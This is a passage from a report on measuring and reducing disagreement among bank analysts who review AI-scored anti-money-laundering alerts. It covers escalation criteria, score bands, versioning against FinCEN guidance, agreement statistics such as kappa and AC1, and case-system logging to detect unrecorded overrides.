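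Their evidence comes mostly from hiring. They cite dozens of studies showing that structured interviews lead to more accurate decisions. In 1956 Kahneman had Israeli army interviewers score recruits on six separate traits. A simple average of the scores predicted later performance better than an overall impression from an unstructured interview. An intuitive judgement made after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

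This supports using a structured method, but it doesn't clearly favour separate judgements over points, since a simple average is itself a kind of points checklist. The army could also find out how its recruits turned out, whereas a bank can rarely find out whether it judged an alert correctly. Members of a venture capital firm that adopted the method told Kahneman and his co-authors that it saved time and improved some investments, but measured effects "will take years to assess".

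*Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* describes a tool for medical research in which reviewers answer set questions in five areas, and an algorithm then suggests a rating for each area and an overall rating. In the rehabilitation review, two reviewers using RoB 2 agreed on 83% of the area ratings, with a kappa of 0.73. That is good agreement, but they didn't also rate the same studies without the tool, so it is hard to say how much the tool contributed.

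A structured form also does little good if people change it or misunderstand it. *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials* cites a survey of 190 users of the original risk-of-bias tool, in which 31% had modified it and around half had trouble understanding how to complete its sections. A bank should expect similar problems with its own form and watch analysts fill it in before relying on it.

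For alerts, it is probably reasonable to use fixed rules for facts that settle the matter alone, such as a customer asking a cashier how to avoid the report, and to have analysts make separate judgements about the other facts. The evidence from hiring and medicine is compatible with this approach but doesn't test it.

### What each score band requires

Analysts use the criteria to decide whether to escalate, and the score band determines how much work the bank requires before anyone closes the alert. These should stay separate, because a high AI score is not a ground for suspicion, and three deposits just under the limit still need an explanation when the score is low. The hypothetical bank could combine the two as follows, keeping its existing rules for the high band.

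| Score band | Open within | Who may close | Steps before closing | Exceptions that need a recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 working days | An analyst and a second reviewer together | Check all listed evidence, answer each condition in writing, get the second signature | Opening late, skipping a step, or changing the band or owner so that the deadline or signature no longer applies |
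| Medium | 10 working days | One analyst | Check all listed evidence, answer each condition in writing | Opening late, skipping a step, or moving the alert to the low band |
| Low | 20 working days | One analyst | Test each condition against the account record, and check the remaining evidence if one holds | Opening late or skipping a step |

Every exception in the last column is an override. An analyst who completes all the steps but closes an alert that meets the escalation criteria, without a supported explanation, has departed from the criteria but not from the treatment for the band. The bank should log these closures separately from overrides so that it can tell whether staff are resisting the score or the wording of the criteria.

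If the written answers add five minutes to each of the 4,000 high- and medium-band alerts, they will take 333 hours a month, or about a day and a half per analyst. The team has room for this, as its reviews take up only about 15 of 21 working days.

### An owner and a deadline for "undecided"

Some alerts will still be unclear after an analyst has completed every step. An "undecided" outcome is useful for these alerts because forcing an immediate choice would hide the doubt. At Monzo, however, staff could close an alert as undecided, and they did so for 45% of transaction-monitoring alerts over six months. The outcome works better as a short hold while the analyst waits for a specific answer.

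The hypothetical bank could send each undecided alert to a named senior investigator, with one written question whose answer would settle it, such as whether the dealer's usual branch was open that day. If no answer comes within five working days, the bank escalates the alert. The alert needs an owner because the analyst will have moved on to the next one, and nobody else would look for the answer. If there were no deadline, marking an alert "undecided" would become the easiest way to clear a hard one, since it requires neither a second signature nor a write-up.

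American filing deadlines won't necessarily force a decision, because the period for filing a SAR doesn't start until the bank has reason to suspect something. But the label doesn't protect the bank. If the analyst's notes already contain a reason to suspect, an examiner could argue that the period began on the day the analyst wrote them.

With 200 undecided alerts a month, the bank would have just under 50 open at any time, which a few investigators could handle. At Monzo's rate, it would have 4,500 undecided alerts a month, and it would be sensible to rewrite the criteria.

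### The case against tight criteria

Criteria drawn from past disagreements describe crimes that analysts have already thought about. A launderer who learns that $8,000 matters can deposit $7,900, and one with a new method may not meet any condition. Analysts may also begin to search for the listed signs and stop there. American policy is moving away from rewarding that sort of compliance. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Director’s Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance*, a rule proposed in April 2026 would judge banks' programmes by their effectiveness more than by technical compliance with process. (FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the US Treasury bureau to which banks send SARs.)

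The most serious worry is that every analyst will make the same mistake. Suppose a new laundering method turns up in ten alerts, and each goes to a different analyst who has a 30% chance of escalating it. The chance that at least one escalates is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and that one escalation might lead the bank to the other nine. If all ten analysts faithfully apply a criterion that doesn't cover the method, the chance is zero.

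So noise does give some protection, but it has serious drawbacks. On average, the same ten analysts would close seven of the ten alerts, and because their thresholds vary, they would also send innocent customers to investigators for no good reason. A bank can get most of the benefit with less harm by letting analysts depart from the criteria openly.

At the hypothetical bank, any analyst could escalate an alert that meets no condition, without asking permission, by writing a sentence that names the fact missing from the criteria. Closing an alert that meets a condition and has no supported explanation would require a reason and a second reviewer in every band. The bank would make closing harder because an investigator can correct a needless escalation, while a wrongly closed alert may never come up again. Someone would read these reasons each month. If four analysts had escalated furniture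 shops because of refunds to foreign cards, such refunds would be a candidate for the next version of the criteria.

This only works if analysts use the route. A month with no departures might mean that the criteria are excellent, or that analysts are too busy or too nervous to write the sentence. To get some idea which it is, a bank can ask an experienced investigator to read a random sample of closed alerts without the criteria at hand.

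### Version numbers and dates

Criteria also have to change when the rules do. On October 9, 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four other regulators published answers to four questions about SARs, including one on documenting decisions not to file. In another answer, they said a bank does not have to file a SAR merely because a customer's transactions fall at or near the $10,000 reporting limit. It must file when the transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the reporting requirement.

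The regulators presented this as a clarification of existing law. Banks must still be able to detect structuring, which means arranging cash transactions to avoid the report, and the legal definition covers transactions "in any amount". But the answer matters for any bank that had been treating closeness to the limit as enough. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* reports that John Hurley, a Treasury under secretary, called the time and expense of reporting structuring data on legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary.

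Suppose version 1 of the hypothetical bank's criterion told analysts to escalate any three cash deposits between $8,000 and $10,000 within ten days. Version 2, in force from December 1, 2025, also requires a sign that the customer arranged the deposits. If a dealer made three such deposits at the usual branch during a well-documented sale, an analyst who escalated the alert in November and one who closed it in December would both be right. If the files don't show which version applied, someone comparing the two decisions would count the difference as noise, and a quality checker using version 2 would mark the November escalation as a mistake.

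The bank could also have kept version 1. The regulators' answer concerns filing, and a bank may want an investigator to review more activity than it expects to report. The answer also doesn't mean that the software should stop raising such alerts. The FFIEC manual still warns that a structuring filter triggered only by more than $10,000 of cash in a day could miss deposits slightly below that limit.

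An AI model trained on decisions made under version 1 would keep giving high scores to deposits near the limit after the change, but from December analysts would close more of those alerts. A manager who didn't know about the new version might conclude that analysts had stopped trusting the score.

Official guidance can also be out of date. In a notice above the SAR section of its manual, the FFIEC says the section awaits an update and refers examiners to the 2025 answers and an earlier set from 2021. America's Credit Unions, a trade association, takes the view in *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements* that the new answers control wherever older guidance differs. If each criterion cites its source and the source's date, the bank can quickly find criteria based on superseded text.

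Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the department is considering higher reporting thresholds and may take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). If the $10,000 limit rose, a condition about deposits of $8,000 to $10,000 would be out of date the same day, so "up to 20% below the reporting limit" is safer wording. The rule proposed in April 2026 would require banks to update their procedures "promptly" after a change that they know significantly alters their risks, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*.

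A version record can be just a number, the date the version took effect, what changed and why, and who approved it. If the criteria change while an alert is open, the simplest rule is to apply the version in force on the day of the decision and store its number with the disposition.

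## Measuring how far analysts disagree

A bank that records which version of its criteria applied to each disposition can tell which past decisions analysts made under the same criteria. It can then give the same alerts to a second analyst, compare how often different analysts escalate, or look for similar past alerts that ended differently. Before doing any of this, it should decide which alerts count as similar.

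### Which alerts count as similar

No two alerts match in every respect, so the bank has to define which alerts count as comparable before anyone looks at the outcomes. Otherwise, someone can nearly always find a difference between the files to excuse inconsistent decisions, or just as easily overlook one to blame an analyst.

Two alerts can be treated as similar if they have the same alert type, score band, customer risk rating and key facts. The key facts should come from the escalation criteria. For cash deposits by a business, they might be whether the deposits came to more than twice the usual amount, whether two or more fell just under the reporting limit, and whether card takings also rose. Software can check all three from the account records without an analyst's opinion.

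The bank should take each item as it stood when the software raised the alert. Monzo's staff could change a customer's risk rating at their own discretion. At a bank like that, a rating taken after the review might reflect the analyst's decision. If analysts gave different ratings to two customers who started with the same one, the two would no longer match, and the bank would miss the disagreement. For the same reason, the definition can't use anything from the analyst's notes.

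A stricter definition leaves fewer alerts to compare. Suppose the hypothetical bank has 12 alert types, three score bands, three risk ratings and three yes-or-no facts, which makes 12 × 3 × 3 × 8 = 864 groups. The bank's 10,000 monthly alerts would average fewer than 12 to a group, and the 1,000 in the high band would average fewer than four. Each further yes-or-no fact halves these averages. It is better to include only facts that would change a careful analyst's decision and to pool several months of alerts under one version of the criteria.

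The bank can test its definition of matching files by showing experienced analysts 50 matching pairs with the outcomes removed and asking whether both alerts in each pair should have the same outcome. If the analysts often say no and give the same reason, the definition is missing a key fact.

### Blind re-review

In a blind re-review, a second analyst decides an alert without seeing the first analyst's decision. Because both analysts review the same alert, differences between customers can't explain a disagreement. Blind re-review is therefore the most direct measure of disagreement, and it uses the definition of similar alerts only to group the results.

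The second analyst also shouldn't see the first analyst's name or notes, or anything that happened after the first review, such as a SAR or a closed account. The account data should stop at the date of that review. If the first analyst could see the AI score, the second should see it too, since otherwise the score could cause a difference between their decisions. The bank should select the alerts at random from all completed reviews, including those that closed the alert.

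People may work differently when a task feels like a test. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Fischman describes the usual criticism of asking judges to decide written scenarios, which is that they hear no advocates, write no opinion and affect nobody's life. He considers sentencing councils more credible because judges separately recommend sentences for actual offenders before discussing them. A bank can test analysts under similarly realistic conditions by putting repeat alerts into the ordinary queue. It can tell analysts that repeats exist without telling them which alerts they are.

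Suppose analysts A and B each decide the same 200 medium-band alerts.

| | B escalates | B closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A escalates | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| A closes | 6 | 180 | 186 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The two analysts agreed on 186 of the 200 alerts, or 93%, but 180 of those agreements were closures, and analysts close nearly every alert. Of the 20 alerts that at least one of them escalated, both escalated only six.

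### Four measures of agreement

Call the alerts that both escalate a, those that only A escalates b, those that only B escalates c, and those that both close d. With N alerts in total, the plain agreement rate is

p = (a + d) / N = 186 / 200 = 0.93.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, compares this with the agreement that would arise if each analyst kept the same escalation rate but picked alerts at random. A escalates 7% and B escalates 6%, so the expected agreement is

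e = (0.07 × 0.06) + (0.93 × 0.94) = 0.878,

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e) = 0.42.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form but uses a different benchmark, γ, which depends on π, the average of the two escalation rates. Here π is 6.5%.

γ = 2π(1 − π) = 0.122,

AC1 = (p − γ) / (1 − γ) = 0.92.

The remaining measure leaves out the alerts that both analysts closed:

agreement on escalations = 2a / (2a + b + c) = 12 / 26 = 46%.

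So the same 200 alerts produce 93%, 0.42, 0.92 and 46%. Two invented variations show why the results are so far apart.

| | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B as above | 93% | 0.42 | 0.92 | 46% |
| Same escalation rates, alerts picked at random | 88% | 0 | 0.86 | 6% |
| 14 disagreements again, but each analyst escalates half the alerts | 93% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 93% |

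The measures nearly coincide when escalations are common, as in the bottom row. When escalations are rare, two analysts who choose at random which alerts to escalate still agree on 88% of alerts, because both close almost everything. Kappa counts only agreement above that level. Perfect agreement would be about 12 percentage points above it, and A and B are five points above it.

AC1 makes a different assumption about chance agreement. Vach and Gerke (2023) explain in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that Gwet assumed raters are certain about some cases and toss a fair coin on the others. Two people tossing coins agree half the time, so chance agreement can never exceed 50%. Gwet estimated the number of coin tosses from how evenly the ratings split, so rarer escalations imply fewer tosses and a smaller deduction for chance agreement. For a fixed agreement rate, AC1 therefore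 rises as escalations become rarer, while kappa falls.

Gwet and three colleagues make a real case for AC1 in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses. On one disorder, four pairs of raters agreed in 88% to 100% of cases, but the pair with the lowest kappa scored only 0.565, compared with 0.757 on AC1. Gwet and his colleagues worry that clinicians will lose confidence in sound diagnoses. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) also emphasises AC1's advantages, using three evaluators' quality ratings of 57 clinical trials.

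Kappa can produce absurd results even when reviewers almost always agree. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a language-model researcher and two anti-money-laundering practitioners checked 28 pieces of reasoning that language models had written about possible laundering. On one step, they were unanimous in 27 of the 28, but kappa was −0.01. On another, all three passed every piece, and kappa was undefined because calculating it meant dividing by zero.

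Still, the second row of the table is a strong argument against relying on AC1 for alerts. Two analysts who escalate at random get 0.86, and they would get 0.85 even if they never escalated the same alert. Vach and Gerke found the same weakness in general. They also point out that γ is the rate at which two unrelated raters with equal rates would *disagree*, which makes it an odd benchmark for agreement. A bank's main worry is an analyst who closes nearly everything without reading it, and Cohen's model of chance fits that analyst much better than a fair coin does.

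Verbal labels add to the confusion. A widely used scale by Landis and Koch calls a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and anything above 0.80 "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch admitted that their boundaries were arbitrary. The scale was devised for kappa, and Vach and Gerke object to using it for AC1. A consultant who applied it to AC1 anyway could calculate the coefficient correctly and still call the agreement between A and B "almost perfect".

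The most useful figure for a bank is probably the agreement on escalations. De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, recommend this kind of measure for medicine, together with its counterpart for negative results. A doctor wants to know whether a colleague would make the same diagnosis, and kappa doesn't measure that directly because it also depends on how varied the patients are. If A or B escalates an alert, there is a 46% chance that the other would too. If one closes an alert, the chance that the other would close it is 360/374, or 96%. The two figures are best treated separately because missing a launderer and escalating an alert needlessly have different consequences.

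Agreement on escalations also needs a benchmark, since it rises with the escalation rate even when analysts pick at random. If both analysts escalate at the same rate r, the benchmark is r itself, and there is a neat link to kappa:

κ = (agreement on escalations − r) / (1 − r).

When analysts escalate 6.5% of alerts, 46% agreement on escalations gives a kappa of 0.42. In the high band, where they escalate 30%, the same agreement would give a kappa of only 0.23. A good report therefore includes all four counts, the agreement on escalations and on closures, and the escalation rate. Kappa is optional, and readers who prefer AC1 can calculate it from the counts.

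### From one pair to a whole team

An agreement score from two analysts applies only to that pair. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), clinicians judged alerts that a statistical model had raised about patients, which is fairly close to what alert analysts do. Within one group of clinicians, agreement on the first question ranged from 61% to 73% depending on the pair, and kappa from 0.23 to 0.45. If a bank's analysts varied as much, testing only one pair could give a result anywhere in that range. The bank should give each repeat alert to an analyst picked at random from the team, so that the result averages over many pairs.

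If average agreement on escalations at the hypothetical bank were 46%, a second analyst would have closed about 290 of the 540 alerts that analysts escalate each month. Since chance decides which analyst reviews an alert first, a second analyst would also have escalated about 290 of the 9,460 alerts that analysts close. Roughly 580 customers a month would get a different outcome from a different analyst.

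Not every recorded disagreement matters, though. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) sorted the disagreements that went to adjudication after medical experts answered questions about cancer patients' records. In about 39% of them, the answers meant the same thing, and another 36% made no clinical difference. Only 8% were clinically significant, and 7% came from ambiguous questions or evidence. A bank whose analysts can dismiss an alert, keep monitoring or escalate might likewise find that many disagreements are between dismissing and monitoring. It should count these separately from disagreements between dismissing and escalating.

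Reading the disagreements can also show that reviewers were using different criteria. In *AMLworld-Compact*, kappa was only 0.10 on the step of matching the facts to a laundering pattern. The language-model researcher failed any reasoning that ended by calling an illicit transaction innocent, while the practitioners gave credit for spotting the relevant signs whatever the conclusion. But the practitioners also disagreed with each other on at least eight of the 28 pieces of reasoning, since the senior one passed 19 and the junior one 27.

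On the final step of the same exercise, kappa was a perfect 1.00 because the researchers had replaced everyone's rating with one that software calculated. A bank would likewise overstate agreement between its analysts if it counted fields that its system fills in automatically.

When two analysts disagree, blind re-review does not show which one was right. It also shows little about whether the same analyst would decide differently on another day, unless some alerts go back to the analyst who first decided them, once that analyst has had time to forget the file.

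### Comparing escalation rates

Second reviews take time, but a bank can also compare analysts using their past decisions, which it already has. If the software assigns alerts at random, all analysts get much the same mix, and lasting differences in their escalation rates must come from the analysts themselves. The alerts don't have to resemble each other, because Fischman's framework requires only that a case's inclusion not depend on who decides it.

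Luck alone produces surprisingly large differences. An analyst with 250 alerts and the bank's average rate of 5.4% would expect 13.5 escalations in a month, with a standard deviation of

√(250 × 0.054 × 0.946) ≈ 3.6.

An analyst's count should fall within 3.09 standard deviations of the average 99.8% of the time, which here means between roughly 2.5 and 24.5 escalated alerts. One analyst could escalate nine alerts and another 18, twice as many, and both counts would be within these limits.

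The limits are wide because the bank is checking 40 people at once. With 95% limits, it would flag about two analysts every month through luck alone. With 99.8% limits, this should happen in about one month in ten. (The formula suggests slightly less, but counts this small exceed the upper limit more often than it assumes.)

A funnel plot charts each analyst's rate against the number of alerts reviewed, with these limits drawn in. It gets its name from the way the limits narrow as the number of alerts grows. The statistician David Spiegelhalter developed the method for comparing hospitals. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions* describes a version with wider limits, for cases where statistical adjustment can't fully account for how ill each hospital's patients were. A bank that assigns alerts at random should be careful with that version, because it has no leftover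 difference in caseload to allow for, and wider limits would hide the disagreement it wants to measure.

Even if nobody falls outside the limits, the team as a whole may vary too much. Suppose the variance of the 40 monthly counts is 25. Chance accounts for 3.57², or 12.8, which leaves 12.2. The square root of 12.2 is 3.5 escalations, or 1.4% of 250 alerts, so the estimated standard deviation of the analysts' true escalation rates is 1.4 percentage points. About two-thirds of analysts would have true rates between 4.0% and 6.8%, so a fairly lenient analyst would escalate 10 alerts in an average month and a fairly strict one 17.

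With 40 analysts and a single month of data, the results are compatible with a true spread anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.1 points. But a variance of 25 would be very unlikely if all the analysts had the same true rate.

### What rates can't show

Fischman works out exactly how much a pair of escalation rates reveals about disagreement. If one analyst escalates 4% of alerts and another 7%, they must disagree on at least 3%, which happens if the stricter one escalates everything the other does. They can disagree on at most 11%, which happens if they never escalate the same alert. In general, disagreement lies between the difference of the two rates and their sum. (If the sum exceeds 100%, the upper limit is 200% minus the sum.)

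He illustrates this with two US Supreme Court justices, who hear the same cases. From 2000 to 2009, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Those rates are consistent with disagreement in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases, and the two actually disagreed in 41%.

For the hypothetical bank, a spread of 1.4 points means that two randomly chosen analysts would disagree on between 1.6% and just over 10% of alerts. If blind re-review found 46% agreement on escalations, they would disagree on 5.8% of alerts. Most of that disagreement would not show up in the escalation rates, because it would come from analysts who escalate similar numbers of alerts but choose different ones.

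The range also limits what a bank can claim about an improvement. If new criteria brought all 40 analysts to the same rate, the lower limit would fall to zero but the upper limit would hardly move. The bank could not tell from the rates whether analysts had begun to agree on individual alerts.

### What studies of judges and radiologists found

Courts often assign cases at random, so their decisions illustrate this method well. Fischman examined 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York's immigration court in 2003. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, one decided in the applicant's favour 2% of the time and another 89%, and the others were spread fairly evenly between them. From the rates, he estimated that two randomly chosen judges would disagree in 29% to 52% of cases.

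He also used the rates to estimate the minimum share of decisions that were wrong. If every case has one right answer, the average judge's error rate is at least the average distance between the judges' rates and the median judge's rate. This minimum was about 20% for the asylum judges. For the hypothetical bank, it is about 1.1%, or 110 wrong decisions a month, though the actual number could easily be several times higher.

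Anderson, Kling and Stith, in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, estimated how much sentences differed between American judges with comparable caseloads, after allowing for chance. In 1986–87, before federal sentencing guidelines, the average prison sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. The equivalent difference between two typical analysts at the hypothetical bank would be 1.6 percentage points on a rate of 5.4%, or nearly 30%.

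How far analysts appear to disagree can depend on which outcome is measured. In felony cases from Cook County, Illinois, Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that judges varied significantly in how often they sent people to prison, but not in the length of the sentences. A bank that measured only escalations could miss large differences in how often analysts mark alerts "undecided" or ask customers for more information.

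A high escalation rate can also reflect either caution or difficulty judging alerts. An analyst who fears missing a launderer, and can't easily tell one from a busy shop, has good reason to escalate more. Standard methods assume that an analyst who escalates twice as often as colleagues is simply more cautious, according to Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022). Their paper, *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studies radiologists and develops a method that allows for differences in skill as well as in preferences.

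A bank can get some idea of whether one analyst is more cautious than another, or worse at telling cases apart, by checking how many of their escalations investigators confirm as suspicious. Suppose two analysts receive the same mix of alerts over a long period. One escalates 200, of which investigators confirm 80, and the other escalates 100, of which they also confirm 80. If the first analyst were only more cautious, the extra 100 escalations should have led to at least a few more confirmed cases. They led to none, so that analyst probably needs training in telling cases apart. Telling the analyst to be less cautious might cut the needless escalations, but it would also lose some of the 80 confirmed cases.

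### Why specialist queues break the comparison

All of this depends on random assignment, and many banks don't assign alerts at random. An analyst who reviews only high-band alerts would escalate about 75 out of 250, while one who reviews only low-band alerts would escalate two or three. Both might be deciding as the bank wants, but on a chart for the whole team, the high-band analyst would be far above the upper limit of 24.5.

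The bank can correct for differences it knows about by calculating how many escalations to expect from each analyst. For an analyst with 100 high-band, 100 medium-band and 50 low-band alerts, the expected number is 30 + 6 + 0.5 = 36.5. Combining the variances for the three bands gives a standard deviation of about 5.2. A similar calculation can allow for alert type and customer risk.

Adjusting for band and alert type can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. If a coordinator gives the most puzzling alerts to the best analyst, that analyst will look strict. Letting analysts choose their own alerts from a shared queue can cause the same problem, because one may pick the easy ones. Comparing specialists only with colleagues in the same queue helps if the software assigns alerts at random within it. If each queue has a single analyst, the method can't separate differences between analysts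 from differences between their alerts, and the bank needs blind re-review.

Fischman took precautions that a bank could copy. He limited his data to one court, one year and one nationality, and left out most claims by people in detention because judges might not have received those at random. But he kept claims that applicants had withdrawn or abandoned, because applicants were more likely to give up if they drew a judge who rarely granted asylum. Dropping those claims would have made the tough judges look more lenient. A bank should likewise count a reassigned alert in the figures of the analyst who first received it. Otherwise, analysts could improve their rates by passing difficult alerts to someone else.

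A bank with specialist queues could also send a small random share of ordinary alerts, perhaps one in ten, to any qualified analyst. Each analyst would then have about 25 comparable alerts a month, or 300 a year. This method is slow, but it avoids doubts about case mix.

### Matched pairs from past cases

The bank can also search its records for similar alerts that ended in opposite ways. It applies its definition of similarity to past alerts, pairs up those that match but had different analysts, and only then looks at the outcomes. The analysts made these decisions under ordinary pressure, without knowing that anyone would compare them. The method works even where specialists handle the alerts, as long as at least two work each queue.

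The bank has to count all the matching pairs as well as the opposite ones, because any large set of decisions will contain some contradictions, and 24 striking examples don't show how common they are. If the 24 came from 300 medium-band pairs, the rate is 8%. Analysts who escalated 6% of alerts at random would produce about 34 opposite pairs, or 11%.

The 8% will probably overstate the disagreement, because alerts that match on a handful of facts can still differ in ways that matter. The furniture dealer's alert and another shop's might have the same type, band, risk rating and pattern of deposits. One analyst might escalate the dealer's alert, while another closes the other shop's after seeing a note that its usual branch was shut that day, which explains the trip across town. Anyone who compared only the matched facts would count these two correct decisions as inconsistent.

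The bank can catch many such cases by giving all 48 files to analysts who haven't seen them, mixed in with other alerts and with the outcomes removed. If the new analysts escalate the same alert in a pair and close the other, the files probably contain a relevant difference that the definition missed. If they treat both alike, the files don't explain the original difference in outcome.

The file can still lack relevant facts. The analyst who closed the shop's alert might have phoned the branch and written nothing down. The new analysts can't know about the call, so they would make a sensible decision look arbitrary. The bank can ask the original analyst, but after six months and 1,500 other alerts, the answer may be a guess. It is fairer to label such a pair "not explained by the record" than "inconsistent". Failing to record the call is also a fault, but the remedy is better notes rather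 than new criteria.

Researchers who study doctors face the same problem. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) examines how doctors decide which patients to test for bacterial infection, using records that omit some of what the doctors saw. To check how much this hidden information mattered, the researchers compared doctors whose tests often came back positive with doctors whose tests rarely did. The bacteria that laboratories found, and their resistance to antibiotics, hardly differed between them. The researchers take this as evidence that hidden information wasn't a strong influence, because the results might well have differed if the doctors had been choosing patients on very different hidden information.

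A bank could compare what investigators found in the alerts each analyst escalated. If investigators kept finding a kind of crime in one analyst's escalations but not in colleagues' matching alerts, that analyst might be using a clue missing from the records. The check covers only escalated alerts because nobody investigates the closed ones.

### How many alerts to review

Only 20 of the 200 alerts that A and B reviewed carry any information about escalation, so the true agreement on escalations could be anywhere from about 25% to 68%. Rules of thumb for sample size from other fields can mislead here. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial hips and knees, used a published table for kappa to set its sample size at 59, but a random sample of 59 medium-band alerts would contain only three or four escalations.

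Sampling escalated and closed alerts separately is much more efficient. The hypothetical bank could take 100 of a month's 540 escalations and 400 of its 9,460 closures, shuffle them together and send them to randomly chosen analysts. The closures also keep reviewers from guessing that every repeat is serious. At 20 minutes each, the 500 reviews would take 167 hours, or about four hours per analyst.

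| Question | Sample | Likely precision |
|---|---|---|
| How often would a second analyst also escalate an escalated alert? | 100 escalated alerts | Within about 10 percentage points |
| How often would a second analyst escalate a closed alert? | 400 closed alerts | If 12 are escalated (3%), a true rate of about 1.7% to 5.2% |
| Did new criteria raise agreement on escalations from 46% to 60%? | About 200 escalated alerts before and 200 after | Would detect the change four times in five |
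| Does one analyst's escalation rate differ from the team's? | Six months, or 1,500 alerts | Limits of 3.6% to 7.2% |

A sample like this contains far more escalations than the ordinary workload, so its overall agreement rate and kappa don't apply to the bank as a whole. The same is true of a sample with equal numbers from each band. If analysts disagreed on 20% of high-band alerts, 7% of medium and 1.5% of low, the simple average would be 9.5%, but the average weighted by the number of alerts in each band would be 5%.

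One month of data is rarely enough to judge an individual analyst. An analyst with a true rate of 8.2%, which is high for this team, would cross the monthly limit only about one time in five. Over six months, the chance rises to about nine in ten if the criteria and the mix of alerts stay the same.

### Acting on the results

If agreement on escalations is low, the next step depends on whether one analyst escalated most of the disputed alerts. A alone escalated eight and B alone escalated six, which doesn't suggest that either is stricter. They differ on which alerts deserve attention, so the bank should find the facts that divided them and rewrite the criterion. If A had escalated all 14 disputed alerts, the two would probably be using different thresholds, and someone with authority would have to decide how much suspicion is enough to escalate.

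An escalation rate outside the limits is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the analyst is wrong, because the outlier may be the only person applying the criteria properly. The bank should first check that the alerts were assigned at random, then compare the analyst with colleagues in the same queue, and finally send a sample of that analyst's alerts for blind re-review.

Turning the team's average into a target would be a mistake. An analyst three escalations short at the end of the month could meet the target by escalating any three alerts, which would bring the analyst's figure closer to the average without making any decision more consistent.

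If new analysts find a relevant difference between the files in a matched pair, the bank adds that fact to its definition of similarity. If the difference was something nobody wrote down, the bank changes what analysts have to record. The remaining pairs are good training examples because each shows two real alerts that analysts should have treated alike under the written criteria.

Whichever method it uses, a bank must also act on what the re-review finds. If a second analyst would escalate 12 of the 400 closed alerts, those 12 should go to a senior investigator straight away, partly because the re-review could start an American bank's filing period for a SAR.

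## Finding overrides that nobody recorded

To find silent overrides, a bank has to compare what its policy required for each alert with what staff did. Giving the alert to a second analyst won't reveal an override, because both analysts may agree that the alert should close, and the second can't tell from the facts whether the first skipped a required step. The comparison depends on how much of the staff's work is logged in the case system, the software analysts use to open, review and close alerts.

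### What the case system has to log

An event log lists everything that happened to each alert, with the time and the person responsible. It has to keep old values as well as current ones. If someone lowers the furniture dealer's alert from high to medium and the new value overwrites the old, the alert will appear to have always been medium.

| What to log | What a checker can't find without it |
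|---|---|
| The AI score, band and model version when the software raised the alert, and at every later change | Closures that broke the rules for the band at the time |
| The list of alerts on the analyst's screen at each pick, with its filters and sort order | Work done out of order |
| When the alert arrived, who opened it and when | Alerts left to age, and suspiciously short reviews |
| Which records the analyst opened | Closures that skipped a required check |
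| Every change of band, priority or owner, with the old and new values and who made it | Changes that removed a deadline or a signature |
| The disposition and each signature, with times | Closures that no second reviewer signed, or that one signed only afterwards |
| The reason for any exception, in its own field, with the time of entry | Whether an override was silent |

The reason needs its own field because analysts may already write a comment whenever they close an alert, as investigators did at the bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied. Software may struggle to tell whether a free-text comment explains closing the alert or skipping a step. The time of entry matters because a reason typed before the closure is much better evidence of a considered exception than one typed three months later, just before an inspection.

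Arrival times are easy to leave out. *Why am I Waiting?* (Lashkevich, Milani and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for working out from an event log why cases wait, but notes that the method covers only waits between one activity and the next, which excludes the time between a case's creation and the first work on it. In alert review, the deadline applies to that first wait. If a bank's log begins when an analyst first opens an alert, alerts that nobody has opened won't be in the log.

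An ordinary database can hold a log of the whole list at each pick, since 10,000 picks a month from lists of 100 alerts produce a million short rows. A bank could also reconstruct the lists from arrivals, assignments and closures if it logs how each analyst had filtered and sorted the screen. An analyst who sorts by customer name may see a low-band alert at the top while the high-band ones are out of sight.

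The record of opened files can show that an analyst never opened the dealer's card takings, but it cannot show whether an analyst who opened them read them.

### Alerts taken out of order

To test the order of work, the bank checks for each pick whether a higher-ranked alert was available to that analyst at that moment. An alert is available if it is unopened, on the analyst's own list or a shared one, within the analyst's skills and not on hold. Suppose an analyst starts the morning with four alerts and no others arrive.

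| Pick | Alert taken | Higher-band alerts left waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | One high, one medium |
| 2 | Low | One high, one medium |
| 3 | Medium | One high |
| 4 | High | None |

The analyst took three alerts out of order, passing over the high-band alert three times and the medium-band one twice. The last pick counts as neither in order nor out of order because only one alert was left.

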